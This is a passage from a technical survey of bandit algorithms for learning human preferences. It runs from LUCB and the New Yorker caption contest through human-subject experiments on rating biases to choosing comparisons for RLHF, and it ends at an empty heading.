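LUCB, an algorithm in the UCB family, addresses this problem by using confidence bounds to find the comparison that matters most for the final recommendation. It stops when that comparison is settled.

1. Show every item once.
2. Call the item with the highest average the leader. Among the others, call the one with the highest upper bound the challenger.
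3. If the leader's lower bound is above the challenger's upper bound, stop and recommend the leader.
4. Otherwise show both items, update the averages and bounds, and go back to step 2.

In the earlier example of 20 ratings, series A averaged 0.70, B averaged 0.60 and C averaged 0.30. Under KL-UCB's bounds, A's true average could be as low as 0.35 and B's as high as 0.96, so LUCB collects one more rating of each. UCB would collect a rating only of B at this point, but later it would show A almost every time. LUCB never collects more than half of its new ratings on the current leader.

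The designer sets the permitted probability of error rather than the number of questions, so the length of the session depends on how close the items are. If the averages for A and B stayed at 0.70 and 0.60 and the margins didn't widen over time, the two intervals would separate after about 540 ratings of each series. No single reader will supply that many ratings, but a magazine with many readers can collect them.

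### The New Yorker caption contest

Every week, *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and readers send in suggestions. A website asks the public to rate them as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny, and advises people to rate more than five but far fewer than five thousand. *Humor in AI*, by Zhang, Jain and colleagues, reports about 7,000 captions and between 500,000 and a million ratings a week. Over eight years and more than 300 contests, the public has supplied over 250 million ratings.

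If the site divided a week's ratings equally, each caption would receive between about 70 and 140. A bandit algorithm instead gives 1,000 to 5,000 ratings to each caption that stands out and fewer than 100 to each caption that is unlikely to win. If the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of a caption's average is 0.04 after 100 ratings and 0.008 after 2,500. The difference matters when several captions near the top are within 0.03 of each other. But the averages are far more accurate for funny captions than for unfunny ones, so the data are better suited to finding the winner than to a model that has to score every caption.

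Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos (2017), in *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, designed an algorithm for this contest. Bob Mankoff had been the magazine's cartoon editor. Their algorithm follows the steps of LUCB, and its upper bound for a caption with s ratings is the largest value m for which

d(average, m) ≤ c ln(κ log₂(2s) / δ) / s,

where d is the divergence that KL-UCB uses, δ is the permitted chance of error, and c and κ are small constants. Unlike KL-UCB's bound, this one doesn't depend on the number of rounds so far. A caption that the public has clearly rejected therefore stays rejected, whereas under UCB1 its bound would slowly rise until the algorithm showed it again. The leader's lower bound uses a smaller δ, divided by the number of rivals. With these settings the algorithm names the best caption with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ.

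As in KL-UCB, the divergence helps most near either end of the scale. Telling a true average of 0.95 from 0.85 takes about a third as many ratings as telling 0.55 from 0.45. With 1,000 simulated captions whose averages were evenly spaced down from 1, Mankoff and colleagues found that the algorithm needed about 20% fewer ratings with these bounds than with bounds that ignore this effect. The less funny half of the captions received only about 15% of the ratings.

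They also replayed two real contests by drawing from ratings the site had already collected, 250 times for each method. In contest 512, where the best caption averaged 0.8, UCB found it much sooner with the new bounds. In contest 558, where the best averaged 0.536, all the bounds did about equally well. Every method in these tests was the same UCB algorithm with different bounds, so the replays can't show how much better adaptive questioning is than random questioning.

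The site has also used such algorithms directly with the public. According to nextml's *Crowdsourcing interface*, the project's documentation, earlier contests used an algorithm called lil'UCB and later ones used KL-LUCB. Contest 559 tried both alongside random choice. nextml's *How well do different adaptive algorithms perform?* reports 5,012 captions, with 250,564 ratings under KL-LUCB and 249,300 under lil'UCB, or about 50 per caption for each. The two algorithms ranked different captions first, with average ratings of 1.77 and 1.83 on a scale where 3 means funny. The ratings from random choice cover only 138 captions and began a day later, so they aren't a fair baseline for a search through 5,012.

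### UCB and its rivals with live comparisons

A smaller experiment from 2015 comes closer to a fair test. In *NEXT*, Jamieson, Jain and colleagues had people on Mechanical Turk compare captions for one cartoon, two at a time, to find the funniest of 25. They posted 1,250 tasks of 25 comparisons each, at $0.15 a task. For each comparison, the system picked one of five algorithms at random to choose the pair, and only that algorithm learned from the answer. Each algorithm therefore received about 6,250 comparisons.

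The five methods were random choice, UCB, Thompson sampling, Beat the Mean and Successive Elimination, which drops captions once they are clearly behind. All except Beat the Mean paired the chosen caption with a random opponent, so their target was the Borda winner. Jamieson and colleagues preferred this target because finding a Condorcet winner generally requires sampling all 300 pairs several times.

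They then gathered the five best captions from each algorithm, which made eight different captions, and asked 1,497 other people to vote for the funniest. The table shows the estimated chance that the two captions with the most votes and the one with the fewest would each beat a random opponent. It also gives upper limits on the standard errors.

| Algorithm | Most votes (21.5%) | Second (17.1%) | Fewest votes (6.1%) |
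|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.632 ± 0.017 | 0.418 ± 0.061 |
| UCB | 0.645 ± 0.017 | 0.653 ± 0.016 | 0.536 ± 0.037 |
| Successive Elimination | 0.640 ± 0.033 | 0.665 ± 0.033 | 0.566 ± 0.031 |
| Random choice | 0.638 ± 0.031 | 0.678 ± 0.030 | 0.621 ± 0.031 |
| Beat the Mean | 0.663 ± 0.030 | 0.657 ± 0.031 | 0.482 ± 0.032 |

UCB's standard errors for the leading captions are about half those of random choice. Halving a standard error takes four times as many answers, so Jamieson and colleagues conclude that UCB and Thompson sampling need only a quarter as much data as random choice, and they recommend both for tasks of this kind. They reached the same conclusion after a replication.

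UCB's advantage applies only to the captions near the top. The standard errors imply that UCB used roughly 900 comparisons on each of its two leaders and fewer than 200 on the caption with the fewest votes, which received about 260 under random choice. The smaller errors also did not settle which caption was best. Both UCB and random choice ranked first the caption that came second in the vote, and the gap between UCB's two leaders is smaller than either standard error. UCB was thus a strong method for narrowing 25 captions to a few, but it combined the answers of 1,250 people and did not have to learn any one person's sense of humor.

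### Volume removal and information gain

Robotics researchers wanted to learn how much a person values each feature of a movement. Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup, for example, may care about speed, height and distance from the table. The robot must weigh these correctly in situations the person never sees, so identifying the best of a few recorded movements isn't enough. Like LinUCB, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) assumes that value is a weighted sum of features. The robot shows the person two movements, asks which is better, and tries to learn the weights from the answers.

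The robot's belief assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. After each answer, the robot uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each set by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The total falls below 1, so the robot scales the probabilities back up. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues named the size of this fall the removed volume and proposed using it to choose questions. For each question, their rule considers the volume that each of the two possible answers would remove and takes the smaller one. It then picks the question for which this value is largest.

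If p is the average predicted chance that the person will choose the first option, the two falls are 1 − p and p. The smaller fall is largest when p is 50%. Volume removal therefore favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict, whatever the reason. A choice between two identical movements gets the highest possible score. Every hypothesis gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer halves all the probabilities, and rescaling them restores the robot's previous belief.

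Questions nearly as useless can come up in practice. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Splitting that range in half means asking whether the owner would prefer 24.9 or 25.1, which few people could say.

Information gain corrects this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

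H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The averages weight each hypothesis by its current probability. H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits, which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which is large when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. The table applies both rules to questions with two equally likely hypotheses.

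| Chance of choosing the first option under each hypothesis | Average | Volume removed, at least | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.15 bits |
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0 bits |

The best questions are those for which the hypotheses make different predictions, each with high confidence. A person can usually answer these easily. Obvious questions also score close to zero, which avoids the saturation that affects the linear widths of Saha's rule. A comparison of two items yields at most 1 bit of information, so telling apart 1,000 equally likely hypotheses takes at least 10 answers on average, however well the system chooses its questions.

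Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. The robot asks another question only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, such as the person's time. It can therefore stop while much is still uncertain, whereas LUCB continues until it has identified the best item with enough confidence, even if this takes thousands of answers.

They tested the approach in several simulated environments and in two user studies with a Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm. The full method, DemPref, starts from movements that the person demonstrates and then asks questions chosen by information gain. They compared it with methods that use only demonstrations or only comparisons, choose questions without considering how hard they are to answer, or combine demonstrations and comparisons in a different order. DemPref learned more efficiently, and users preferred it. Part of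 that advantage comes from the demonstrations, so only the comparison with other ways of choosing questions is evidence for using information gain.

The evidence against volume removal extends beyond DemPref. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* cites earlier work in which information gain did better than volume removal on two measures. The first is the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which researchers can compute only for simulated people because a real person's true weights are unknown. The second is how accurately the system predicts answers it hasn't seen, which researchers can also check with real people.

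### Learning only what affects behavior

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty, including uncertainty that doesn't affect what the system will do. Suppose a system has two equally likely hypotheses about a reader of comics. Both give the office strip a value of 3. One gives the family strip 1 and the political strip −1, and the other reverses these values. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing the family strip with the political strip yields 0.47 bits, and comparing the office strip with either yields 0.03 bits. A system that maximizes information gain would therefore ask the reader to compare two strips it will never recommend, since the office strip is the best under both hypotheses.

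In the same paper, Ellis and colleagues object that this wastes questions. Many different weights can lead to the same choices, and some weights matter for only a few items, but information gain treats them all as equally worth learning. It also ignores where the system will use what it learned. A robot might learn from simulated movements and then work in a real kitchen. A language system might learn from comparisons of single paragraphs and then have to score scientific articles, which most people find harder to judge.

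Their remedy asks the designer for a function f that measures how well two reward functions agree in the respects that matter. The system then chooses the question after which two hypotheses drawn at random from its updated belief would agree most, on average. Ellis and colleagues show that this means maximizing the sum, over the possible answers q, of

E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)],

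where w and w′ are independent draws from the current belief. The system can compute this from one set of draws, without working out a new belief for every possible answer to every question.

For the comics reader, let f be the share of pairs that two hypotheses put in the same order. The hypotheses agree on two of the three pairs, so the expected agreement between two random draws starts at 0.83. Comparing the family strip with the political strip raises it to 0.93, while comparing the office strip with the family strip raises it only to 0.84. If f is instead 1 when two hypotheses name the same best strip and 0 otherwise, the agreement is already 1 and no question can improve it. So a designer who wants the full ranking would ask about two unpopular strips, while one who wants only the best strip could end the interview. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of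 a hypothesis's probability after the answer.

Ellis and colleagues tried versions of f that measure whether two reward functions predict the same answers, rank items alike, or match on EPIC, an existing measure of distance between reward functions. They tested these versions in an artificial environment, in a simulated assistive robot that had to apply its learning to a new setting, and on language data. The new rule's largest reported advantage over information gain was 85%, at learning rewards that carried over to new settings, which is the situation that suits information gain least. When the questions and the later use come from the same set of items, the new rule has less irrelevant detail to skip.

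An earlier rule by Wilde and colleagues aims only to find the best movement. It picks two plausible hypotheses for which acting on one would be the worst mistake if the other were true, and the person compares the best movement under each. According to Ellis and colleagues, this rule finds the best movement sooner than information gain does, but it requires a way to compute the best movement for any set of weights. Like Relative UCB, it uses its questions to compare options that could still be the winner, although it comes from robotics research.

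### Optimal design: questions fixed in advance

All the methods so far wait for each answer before choosing the next question, so they have to choose quickly or people will notice the delay. Jamieson and colleagues put the limit on this delay at about 400 milliseconds. The network uses most of that, leaving 50 to 100 milliseconds to update the model and choose a question. Waiting for each answer is also awkward when hundreds of people are answering at the same time.

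Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, avoid the wait by choosing all the questions beforehand. Each question asks a person to score or rank a list of items, such as several answers to one prompt. The method aims to order the items in every list correctly, and its loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order. Because the goal is to learn the whole preference function, the method has no reason to favor items that people like.

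Their algorithm, Dope, assumes that an item's value is a weighted sum of d features. It assigns each question i a probability π(i) and picks the probabilities that maximize

log det V, where V = Σ π(i) Aᵢ Aᵢᵀ.

When people rank items, the columns of Aᵢ are the differences between the features of the items in question i, so V has the same role as the matrix in Saha's rule. A larger determinant means less overall uncertainty about the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues extend a classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz to prove that the same probabilities also minimize the largest uncertainty about any question. The system then draws questions at random with these probabilities until the budget runs out, fits the weights, and sorts every list.

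Suppose there are 100 possible pairs of comics. In 99 of them the strips differ only in office humor, and in one they differ only in politics. If the system picks 100 questions at random, the political pair comes up once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it never comes up. Dope gives the political pair a probability of ½, so it comes up about 50 times. If the reader gives scores instead of rankings, the worst squared error after n questions falls at a rate of about d²/n, regardless of the number of possible questions. For a set as unbalanced as this one, the corresponding guarantee for random choice is d times the number of possible questions, divided by n.

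For d features, Dope never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions, which is 55 for 10 features. The designer can give them to any number of people at once, but Dope can't change the questions in response to the answers. This matters little when answers are scores with noise of constant size. When answers are comparisons, however, a strong preference can make the answer so predictable that the question teaches little. If the first ten answers show that a reader strongly dislikes politics, Dope's list will still include questions about politics with obvious answers. A designer could reduce this waste by collecting answers in a few batches and computing a new design for each, with less weight on questions whose answers are already predictable.

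### Where these studies used UCB

In the caption studies, Jamieson and colleagues tested UCB and Beat the Mean against random choice with live participants, and Mankoff and colleagues compared only UCB algorithms. Among the studies of dedicated methods, Bıyık and colleagues list no UCB or dueling-bandit algorithm among the methods they compared with DemPref. Ellis and colleagues claim an advantage over information gain, but not over UCB. Mukherjee and colleagues report a lower ranking loss than several baselines but make no claim about UCB, and they explain that their task is neither to minimize regret nor to identify the best arm.

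The omission is reasonable when the goal is to learn every weight, but some systems only need to find a person's favorite. These experiments show that information gain beats volume removal, but not whether it would find the favorite in fewer questions than LUCB or Relative UCB with the same model of the person.

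## From 2018: tests of the assumptions on real people

UCB's guarantee assumes that each arm's average reward stays fixed, that every answer reflects only the person's own enjoyment of the item, that asking carries no penalty, and that the person keeps answering until the last round. Simulated users are usually built to meet these conditions, so experiments with them can't show what happens when one fails. Most work on the problem is theoretical and replaces one condition at a time with a different model of the user. Liu and colleagues' comics experiment tested the first condition, fixed average rewards, on real people.

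### The same comics in two orders

Each participant rated 50 comics in under 30 minutes and received $7.50. After every comic, they answered a question about it, such as how many characters it showed. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 got enough of these questions right for the researchers to use their data.

For two of the groups, no algorithm chose the comics. One group of 40 people saw the five series in rotation, and another 38 people saw them in blocks of ten comics per series. Both groups read the same 50 comics, with the strips within each series in the same order. If every series had a fixed average rating, the two groups should have given it about the same average. The table shows the average rating in rotation minus the average rating in blocks.

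| Series | All readers | Daily comics readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal politics | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Conservative politics | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |

Overall, people rated every series higher in rotation, by up to 0.57 points on the nine-point scale. Liu and colleagues report a significant difference for the two political series and the family series, using a test that allows a 10% chance of any false positive. At the more usual 5%, the difference for the family series would not be significant. The small overall differences for the gag and office series combine opposite reactions from two groups. The 33 daily readers preferred blocks for every series, while the 45 less frequent readers preferred rotation. The less frequent readers may still have been exploring their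 interests, or they may tire of a series sooner.

The published margins of error are probably too small. Liu and colleagues calculated the 95% interval for the liberal strip, 0.30 to 0.84, by resampling the ratings separately at each position in the sequence. This ignores that someone who likes a series will rate most of its strips highly. The p-values should avoid this problem, since the paper describes reshuffling whole participants, but they closely match the narrow intervals.

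The participants' totals allow a rough check on whether the differences between groups could be chance. For the rotation group, the paper reports 216 to 417 as a 95% confidence interval for the average total of 50 ratings, but this is too wide. Totals can only run from 50 to 450, so with 40 people the margin on the average could not exceed about 60 points either way. The interval does fit the spread of individual totals, with a standard deviation of about 50, or 1 point in a participant's average rating. With groups of about 40, the margin on the difference between two groups' average ratings is then about 0.5, which is larger than the 0.30 difference found across all five series. By the same calculation, the less frequent readers' preference for rotation was 0.94 ± 0.64, and the daily readers' preference for blocks was 0.59 ± 0.75. The first result is reasonably good evidence that average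 ratings can move within half an hour, but the second could be chance.

The experiment also can't show why the ratings changed. Reading in blocks means more repetition, but it also confines each series to one part of the session, so a series near the end gets lower ratings if people are getting bored. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few people normally read 50 comics in one sitting.

If averages do depend on what came before, the best single arm may no longer be a useful benchmark. Suppose a reader rates an office strip 7 after a strip from another series but 5 after another office strip, and always rates family strips 6. Showing only office strips yields about 5 per comic, showing only family strips yields 6, and alternating yields 6.5. Alternating therefore has negative regret relative to the best single series. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms with the best sequence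 for this reason. UCB has a further problem because its estimate for office strips depends on how it has scheduled them.

Theorists had already proposed bandit models in which an option's reward falls each time it is shown, or depends on how long ago it was last shown. If frequent and occasional readers react in opposite ways, no single rule of this kind will fit both groups.

### Seven ways to choose the next comic

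The other participants either chose each series themselves or had one of four algorithms choose it. One of the algorithms, explore-then-commit, tries all the arms for a fixed period and then stays with the best. The table includes the two fixed orders. Its last two columns show the share of participants who felt the comics had captured their preferences well and the share who would rather choose comics themselves than have a system recommend them.

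| Method | People | Average total | Captured preferences | Would rather choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324.5 | 77% | 59% |
| UCB | 40 | 323.7 | 75% | 50% |
| Free choice | 74 | 319.4 | 81% | 72% |
| Rotation | 40 | 316.5 | 78% | 63% |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312.4 | 73% | 68% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 41 | 307.6 | 80% | 59% |
| Blocks | 38 | 301.6 | 63% | 66% |

UCB's lead over simple rotation is 7.2 points, or 0.14 per comic. Individual totals vary so widely that two groups of 40 will often differ by 10 points or more even when the methods are equally good. Reliably detecting a gap of 7 would take nearly 800 people per method. Liu and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory, and the ranking is not evidence that UCB pleases people more than Thompson sampling, rotation or their own choices. The spread is useful for planning a larger trial. Asking all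 participants to rate the same few strips first would probably reduce the number needed, since some of the spread must come from differences in how generously people rate.

The version of UCB also matters, because it used the standard bonus without rescaling the scores, which made it nearly greedy. If a reader gives the first strip of a series a 3 while another series averages 7, the low series has an index of only 5.8 by round 50 and is never shown again. Every participant saw the same first strip from a given series, so one weak strip could count against a series across the whole UCB group.

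Explore-then-commit was even less cautious, exploring for six comics (one from each series and a second from one of them) and then committing to one series for the remaining 44. Epsilon-greedy also mostly chose the series with the best average, yet its participants' total was 16 points below UCB's. That gap gives some idea of how much chance affected the results in the table.

The version of Thompson sampling tested here drew a plausible single rating for each arm, whereas the standard version draws a plausible average. Suppose a reader gives series A a 6, 7 or 8 equally often, and series B a 5, 6 or 7. A single rating of B beats one of A 22% of the time, counting ties as half, so this version would keep showing B that often even after thousands of ratings. Its prior also counted as one imaginary rating at each of the nine scores, and these still made up almost half of the evidence after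 ten real ratings of a series. Its low total is therefore a poor guide to how standard Thompson sampling would have done.

Only half of UCB's users wanted to choose for themselves, compared with 72% of those who had done so. This is weak evidence that UCB's recommendations made people content to give up control, because people who have just spent half an hour choosing may favor what they are used to. Across the other five groups without a choice, 63% wanted one, and with 40 people in the UCB group, the 13-point difference could easily be chance. The gap between UCB and free choice was also the largest of six such gaps, so an effect of UCB is a reasonable hypothesis for another trial but not a finding. Only the blocks group was significantly less satisfied than the free-choice group, and the interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 35 percentage points.

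### Ratings that follow earlier ratings

The participants in the comics test rated alone, whereas visitors to a public website can often see others' ratings, which may influence their own. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which forum posts were more likely to receive upvotes if the site had added one at the start. They analyze two models of such herding in which a user enjoys an item with probability q, but the system observes only whether the user gives it a public like.

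In one model, only the average so far influences people. For example, the chance of a like might be

(1 − w) × q + w × (share of likes so far),

where w is the weight that users give to other people's opinions. The share of likes still converges to q, because whenever it is too high, new users pull it back down. But the convergence can be slow. If w = 0.75, halving the error takes about 16 times as many ratings, compared with 4 times for independent ratings. Tang and Ho's version of UCB widens its bonus to match, and its average regret per round still falls to zero. Their proof covers other formulas as well, including some under which the share of likes settles away from q, but the designer has to know the formula in order to work back to q.

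The other model adds the number of ratings. Users treat their own experience as worth m ratings and combine it with the n ratings already there:

chance of a like = (m × q + number of likes so far) / (m + n).

With m = 5, the first user reports honestly, but after 95 ratings a user's own experience has a weight of only 5%, so early luck permanently affects the share of likes. If q = 0.6, this share settles at a random value with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, and an item with q = 0.5 ends up with a higher share about 36% of the time. Tang and Ho prove that no bandit algorithm can prevent regret from growing linearly with the number of rounds. Later ratings mostly repeat earlier ones, so even infinitely many contain only a finite amount of information about q.

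If people rate honestly when they see no earlier ratings, the system can solve the problem by hiding ratings from the first 100 of 10,000 users, learning which item is best, and then showing ratings to the rest. In general, hiding ratings from the first T^α of T users is enough for any α between 0 and 1. Tang and Ho prove these results mathematically but don't test which model describes real users. An experimenter running a UCB baseline on a public site can avoid the question by hiding ratings from everyone.

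### Distorted ratings

People can also distort their ratings without seeing anyone else's. A harsh critic might compress the differences among poor items and exaggerate those among good ones. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies distortions that keep the items in the right order on average. Its main example is a person who reports the square of the true value, with some noise, on a scale from 0 to 1.

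Squaring turns true values of 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap Δ between them from 0.1 to 0.03. The number of trials UCB1 needs to tell two items apart grows with 1/Δ², so it needs about 11 times as many. Values of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81, which widens the gap to 0.17 and cuts the trials needed to about a third. This kind of distortion could therefore help UCB find a favorite among good items while making the ratings worse for learning the whole preference function.

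Ji and colleagues consider a fixed set of data, so their algorithm can't collect more to correct an optimistic mistake. It therefore subtracts a margin from each average instead of adding one. In the worst case, squaring makes its error fall at a rate of 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n. They also prove that if some options have few ratings and the noise includes rare extreme values, the algorithm can keep choosing badly however much data it has. This result is less of a concern on a scale from 1 to 9, because the noise in their proof has no upper limit.

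Ji and colleagues find that the apparent advantage of comparisons over ratings disappears when the same distortion affects both. Without distortion, the error from comparisons falls at a rate of 1/√n. With it, ratings in a two-item problem need fewer answers than comparisons whenever the variance of the rating noise is 4 or less. This is easy to meet, because average ratings in the theorem lie between 0 and 1. Values in the Bradley-Terry model are limited to the same range, so the best possible item would beat the worst in only 73% of comparisons. If people can tell good items from bad ones more reliably than that, comparisons do better than the theorem suggests.

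Ji and colleagues conclude that the practical success of comparisons is a reason to believe that people compare with less bias than they rate. That is plausible, but the theorem can't establish it. An experimenter choosing between a rating-based UCB baseline and a dueling one would have to collect ratings and comparisons from the same people and see which better predict their later choices.

### People who don't yet know what they like

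Someone who has never read a political comic can't say reliably whether they prefer it to an office comic. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person. In each round, the person requests an arm, the robot chooses which arm to use, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees the requests but never the rewards.

If the person knows their own taste and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can choose whichever arm the person has requested most often. Its total expected regret then stays bounded however long the process lasts. This is an easier problem than an ordinary bandit, where regret has to grow at least logarithmically.

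The same rule can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Suppose the better of two arms disappoints the person on the first try. The person stops requesting it, the robot concludes that it is worse, and neither ever tries it again. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this by forcing trials of each arm at increasingly long intervals, much as Robbins proposed in 1952. This works if the person most often requests the arm with the best average reward so far.

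A person who learns badly alone can still be easy for a robot to help. A person following the win-stay, lose-shift strategy requests the same arm again after a good experience and switches after a bad one. Without help, this person's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But each request reveals the previous reward exactly, so the robot can run any bandit algorithm, including UCB.

Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four arms and yes-or-no rewards, and trained a neural network to act as the robot. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the person's total reward. Upper credible limit is a noisy variant of UCB that researchers use to model human choices. The Gittins index is a nearly optimal strategy for this problem.

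| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot wrongly assumed that people knew their own preferences, its help was worse than no help in all but one case. A wrong model of how people learn could also do harm, since the person who used an epsilon-greedy strategy benefited only when the robot assumed exactly that strategy. All of these people were simulated, and real people may not follow any of the five strategies.

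The problem is worst for systems that learn from requests, clicks or choices made before the person has tried the items. A UCB baseline that asks for a rating after each comic largely avoids it, because the system and the reader learn from the same experience. In a dueling version, readers should see both comics in full before they choose.

In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the system receives even less information, only whether the user accepts or rejects each recommended item. The user tries recommended items and keeps a confidence interval for each, much as UCB does. The user rejects an item only if its upper bound is no higher than another item's lower bound.

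Early acceptances contain little information because a curious user accepts almost anything, and early rejections can be wrong because the user may have had bad luck with a good item. If the user's intervals are like UCB1's, the system needs on the order of 1/δ recommendations to find the best item with an error probability of at most δ. With direct ratings, the number grows only as ln(1/δ). Reducing the error probability from 10% to 1% therefore takes ten times as many recommendations without direct ratings, but only twice as many with them.

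Yao and colleagues' algorithm, BAIR, first builds up the user's experience by recommending each item until the user rejects it, cycling through the set repeatedly. Once the user has accepted enough recommendations to judge well, BAIR keeps recommending the item with the fewest acceptances and permanently drops any that the user rejects. In 1,000 simulated problems with five items and δ = 0.1, it always found the best item, after 737 recommendations on average. Track-and-Stop, a leading algorithm for best-arm identification, treated acceptances as rewards. It needed 1,069 recommendations and found the best item 97% of the time. Recommending items evenly for as long as BAIR ran found the best item only 57% of the time. UCB was not among the baselines. A process that takes 737 recommendations would suit an app that someone uses every day but not an interview.

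### Paying for answers

Standard regret counts the enjoyment lost on poor items but not the effort of rating them. In *Bandits with costly reward observations* (2023), Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues charge a cost c for each reward that the algorithm observes, such as the pay of a human moderator. The algorithm can also act without asking. They prove that total regret, including these payments, must then grow at least in proportion to

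c^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

over T rounds, and they give an algorithm that matches this rate.

A rough calculation shows where these powers come from. If the system pays c for each of m answers, its estimates are off by about 1/√m, so over T rounds it loses about T/√m by choosing the wrong arm. Adding the payments gives a total loss of cm + T/√m, which is smallest when m is about (T/2c)^(2/3). With 10,000 rounds and a cost of 0.1 per answer, the system should stop asking after about 1,360 answers, for a total loss of about 400. UCB asks in every round, so it pays 1,000 for the answers alone. When answers have a cost, an experimenter should at least let a UCB baseline stop asking and continue with the arm that looks best.

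A long article takes more effort to judge than a comic. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) allows for this by extending the problem to costs that depend on the chosen action.

### People who leave

A person who is bored or annoyed can stop answering. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) uses the example of a company that decides how many emails to send each customer. The company earns more by sending more emails, but each customer has a hidden limit and unsubscribes for good if the company exceeds it. The company knows how limits vary across customers, but not the limit of any one person.

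Johari and Schmit prove that the company should pick one level and keep it, rather than start low and increase it gradually. Suppose the company plans to send two emails a week now and four later. Customers whose limit is below two leave whether it sends two or four, so the choice matters only for those who tolerate at least two. If four is the right number once the company knows that a customer tolerates two, it is already the right number now. Experimenting has no value because the company learns that a level is too high only when the customer leaves. If limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward equals the level, the best level is ½, and half of the customers leave immediately. Ordinary UCB would try higher levels because it has little data on them, and each attempt could make the customer leave.

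The answer changes if annoyed customers sometimes complain and stay. The company should then adjust its level for a while, but stop before it knows the limit exactly, because more precision isn't worth the risk. It should start above the best constant level if customers seldom leave, and below that level if they leave easily and the company cares about the long run.

If the company doesn't know how limits vary, it can learn from one customer after another. Johari and Schmit treat each constant level as an arm and each customer as a round, and prove that UCB's regret over n customers grows no faster than √(n ln n). In simulations with 2,000 rounds, a method that first measured the limits of 110 customers and then settled on one level had lower regret. But that method was given how much each level would earn and the exact limits of those 110 customers, while UCB used only rewards. The difference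 in regret therefore reflects that extra information more than a weakness in how UCB explores.

The comics test can't show whether some algorithms drive people away, because Liu and colleagues paid in full only the participants who finished, and analyzed only those participants' data. When people are free to stop, dropouts can distort the comparison, because a method's average rating goes up if it bores its least interested readers into quitting. An experimenter should report how many people left under each method and compare the total enjoyment of everyone who started.

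## From 2024: choosing comparisons to train language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators or a judge model read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training a language model this way often takes tens of thousands of comparisons, more than one person could answer. Each answer costs money, especially when it takes an expert, so researchers have looked for ways to choose which responses to compare. Several researchers took their selection rules from dueling bandits.

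### From prompts to a dueling bandit

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe the usual way to frame language model training as a bandit problem. In each round, a random prompt serves as the context, and the candidate responses are the arms. The system picks two responses and receives the annotator's preference between them.

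Most prompts appear only once, so the system rarely tries the same arm twice. It has to generalize from one prompt to the next through features, which usually come from a language model's internal representation of the prompt and the response. Paid annotators also lose nothing by reading a poor response, so regret no longer measures real harm. The comparisons matter because another model will train on them.

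That training takes one of two forms. The older one fits a reward model to the comparisons, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, and then trains the language model to maximize

average predicted reward − λ × (divergence from the original model),

where the second term keeps the language model from drifting too far. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It adjusts the language model itself so that the chosen response becomes more probable, and the rejected one less probable, than under the original model.

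The penalty for drifting may reduce the need to explore. Lee and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, the regret of a purely greedy algorithm grows no faster than (ln T)² over T rounds, provided the responses' features vary enough in every direction. The bound also contains a factor of d⁴ for d features. With d = 10 and all other factors equal to 1, the bound is about 850,000 after 10,000 rounds, which is too large to be useful for a project of that size. The result is still a reason to include greedy choice among the baselines.

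In an early example, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and three co-authors used Double Thompson Sampling to choose comparisons for training a reward model. Double Thompson Sampling requires samples of possible rewards, but an ordinary reward model gives only one number per response, with no measure of uncertainty. They therefore used an ensemble of small networks, which estimate the reward from features that a fixed-weight language model computes for each prompt and response.

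### ActiveUltraFeedback

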